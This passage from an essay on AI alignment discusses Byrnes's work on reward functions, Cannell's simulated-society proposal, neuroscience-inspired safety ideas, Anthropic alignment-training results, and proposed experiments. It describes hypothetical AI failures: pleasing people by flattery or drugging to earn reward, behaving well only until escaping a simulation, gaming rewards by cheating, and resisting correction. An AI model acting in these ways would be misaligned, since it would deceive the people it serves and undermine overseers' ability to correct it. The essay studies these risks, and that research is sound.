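Real help beats flattery if $2w + 3 > 4$, that is, when $w$ is above 0.5. It beats drugging everyone if $2w + 3 > 10w - 5$, that is, when $w$ is below 1. Any setting between 0.5 and 1 works. But if the machine invents a better drug with a sympathy reward of 20, real help beats that drug only when $w$ is below about 0.44. Since $w$ must still be above 0.5 to beat flattery, no setting works.

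Byrnes considers a similar question in a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist. The optimist argues that very strong sympathy overrides everything else and very weak sympathy does nothing, so a useful range must lie in between. This does not follow, because the example shows that the useful range can disappear as the machine becomes more capable. The pessimist also replies that the argument isn't conclusive, and Byrnes regards the right balance as an open problem.

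Byrnes also worries that people may be honest partly because they could get caught, a risk that a machine far more intelligent than the people around it might never face. He concludes that some pride in honesty can survive a large difference in power, but only if it develops in the right way. He is drawn to the idea of a machine that finds confusion unpleasant, enjoys understanding things, and so comes to take pride in sharing the truth, but he calls this route convoluted and says it needs more scrutiny.

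### The missing reward function

An inborn circuit has no concept of a friend, so it is unclear how it could produce a reward when a friend is happy. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), Byrnes tries to explain how such a circuit might connect to concepts the brain has learned. He admits in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* that his answers are hypotheses and need much more experimental evidence, including maps of the brain's wiring.

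No one can yet write a reward function that would reliably produce kindness, and even a good description of the human reward function might not be enough. A machine would have a different body, a different childhood and perhaps far more power, so the same drives could lead to different behaviour. Byrnes therefore wants to understand human instincts well enough to predict how a machine with a modified set would behave, rather than copy them exactly.

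Jake Cannell's 2022 proposal, *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, relies more on trial and error. "LOVE" stands for "learning other's values or empowerment". An agent built this way would learn what others want and help them achieve it, or increase their ability to achieve whatever they want. Empowerment is useful when the agent is unsure what they want. For example, if it does not know whether its neighbour wants to go fishing or visit the market, it can still repair the road that leads to both.

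Cannell would put small societies of agents into closed simulations and test which designs produce altruists. Developers would then improve the best designs, drawing on how empathy and love work in the brain. The simulations would let them observe what an agent does once it has gained power over the others, which they could not safely try in the real world. But commenters saw a conflict between making the simulation realistic enough to test good values and keeping the agents from escaping. An agent that recognised that it was in a simulation might also behave well only until it got out.

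*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a roadmap by Patrick Mineault and colleagues, reviews a wider range of ideas from neuroscience. Some, such as copying how the visual system represents the world, are meant to make AI more robust. Methods for studying neurons could help people inspect artificial networks. Finetuning models on brain recordings depends on enough good recordings, and a detailed simulation of a whole human brain is a long way off. The idea closest to Byrnes's programme is to infer what the brain is trained to seek. Behaviour alone is weak evidence of what the brain seeks, because different rewards can produce the same behaviour, as they did for the agent that ran past the coin. Researchers would probably need to study the circuits that produce the rewards.

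### The comparison with children

Parents have two advantages that AI developers lack. They share evolved instincts with their children, whose brains already make disapproval unpleasant, so a frown works. Children also depend on their parents for years and can't leave home or copy themselves, so adults have plenty of time to correct behavior such as biting while the child is still weak.

Byrnes considers a machine that thinks 1,000 times as fast as a person and could go through 20 years of experience in about a week. If its upbringing required 5,000 hours of live conversation with people, the conversations alone would take about 30 weeks without a break. Many copies could talk to different people at once, but developers in a hurry would still be tempted to skip the conversations. Byrnes thinks the machine might learn most of what it needs from videos of people. His version of raising a machine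 could therefore rely heavily on recorded data, with innate drives determining what the machine learned from it.

Even with shared instincts and years of supervision, some children turn out badly. In a reply to a reader of *6 reasons why alignment is hard discourse seems alien to*, Byrnes attributes sociopathy mainly to weak approval and sympathy rewards. If he is right, a loving upbringing may do little to give such children good values. Experience matters too, because severe neglect can harm children whose instincts were normal at birth, and people from different cultures grow up with different ideas of a good life. A society can cope with a few dangerous adults because they are no stronger than their neighbours. The same failure rate would be much less acceptable in a machine that its developer could copy a million times.

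The effects of upbringing may also fade. Byrnes points out that parents can influence a child who lives at home, but the child often adopts other habits after growing up and spending years in a distant city. A machine that keeps learning might likewise be shaped less by its early lessons over time and more by its innate rewards and current surroundings. Early lessons would still matter if the machine made irreversible decisions while it was young, or changed its own code to protect the values it already had.

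Byrnes's argument applies less directly to language models, because a model trained to predict human text is rewarded for imitating people, while a wolf has no drive to imitate its owner's manners. Learning to produce a character's comments changed the choices of the models that Minder and colleagues trained, though these models had no innate sympathy. Built-in drives are likely to matter more for a machine that learns mostly by trial and error, because such learning strengthens any behavior that earns a reward, including cruelty.

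### Alignment training that carries over

Developers would not need to raise an AI to have good values if they could reliably add those values afterwards. Research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives mixed evidence that they can. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. This cut the models' own misbehaviour to about zero on a test of fictional dilemmas, even though the test required them to act rather than give advice. Training on stories about AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, which explains how the model should act and why.

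Training directly on cases like those in the test worked less well, improving scores on that test but not on separate audits. Perhaps the direct examples taught the models what to do in one kind of situation, while the advice and explanations taught them reasons that also applied elsewhere. The models had already learned a great deal before this training began, so the results count against the idea that values must be present from the first token.

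Jack Lindsey, of the company's interpretability team, was less encouraging in an update on the team's priorities later in 2026. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some training can carry over on certain tests, because Lindsey is describing what often happens in practice. The failure of direct examples in the earlier study is one instance of the poor generalization he describes.

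Late training therefore has a mixed record, but that does not show that early training would do better. Minder and colleagues compared early comments with the same comments at the end of pretraining, not with the advice and explanations that worked for Kutasov and colleagues. Minder and colleagues also post-trained on only about 76 million tokens of answers, compared with 2.7 billion tokens of early comments.

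### A result that would favour raising

A fair experiment would teach several models the same moral lessons, some throughout pretraining, some at the end of it, and some only afterwards. Some of the late lessons should use the kind of explanation that worked for Kutasov and colleagues. The pipeline in *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, which their work inspired, could supply suitable material. It has a language model invent a realistic situation for each desired trait, then checks that the situation would bring the trait out.

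The researchers should train at least five models of each kind with different starting weights, to measure how much the results vary by chance. All the models should then go through the same long period of reinforcement learning, in which cheating sometimes earns a higher reward. The final tests should put the models in unfamiliar situations where nobody appears to be watching, and should include requests to accept correction.

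If the models with early lessons still behaved better at the end, by more than different starting weights could explain, that would favour raising good values over adding them afterwards. If those models also resisted correction, the advantage would be much less attractive. If the late explanations worked equally well, developers would have good reason to prefer them, because late training is easier to redo. In Minder and colleagues' study, writing the comments took about 13,000 hours of graphics-processor time and each pretraining run took another 6,300, while writing the post-training answers took only about 160. A developer who found a mistake in the constitution after pretraining would have to rewrite the comments and repeat the pretraining.

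Testing innate drives requires a different experiment. Researchers could train reinforcement learners in a simulated society, some with a built-in reward for others' wellbeing and some without, and give half of each group a careful upbringing and half a careless one. Byrnes's theory predicts that the careful upbringing would produce lasting kindness only in learners with the built-in reward. The researchers could then give some of the grown-up learners so much power that the others could no longer reward or punish them. If only the learners with both the built-in reward and the careful upbringing stayed kind, that would be good evidence for raising an AI with built-in social drives.
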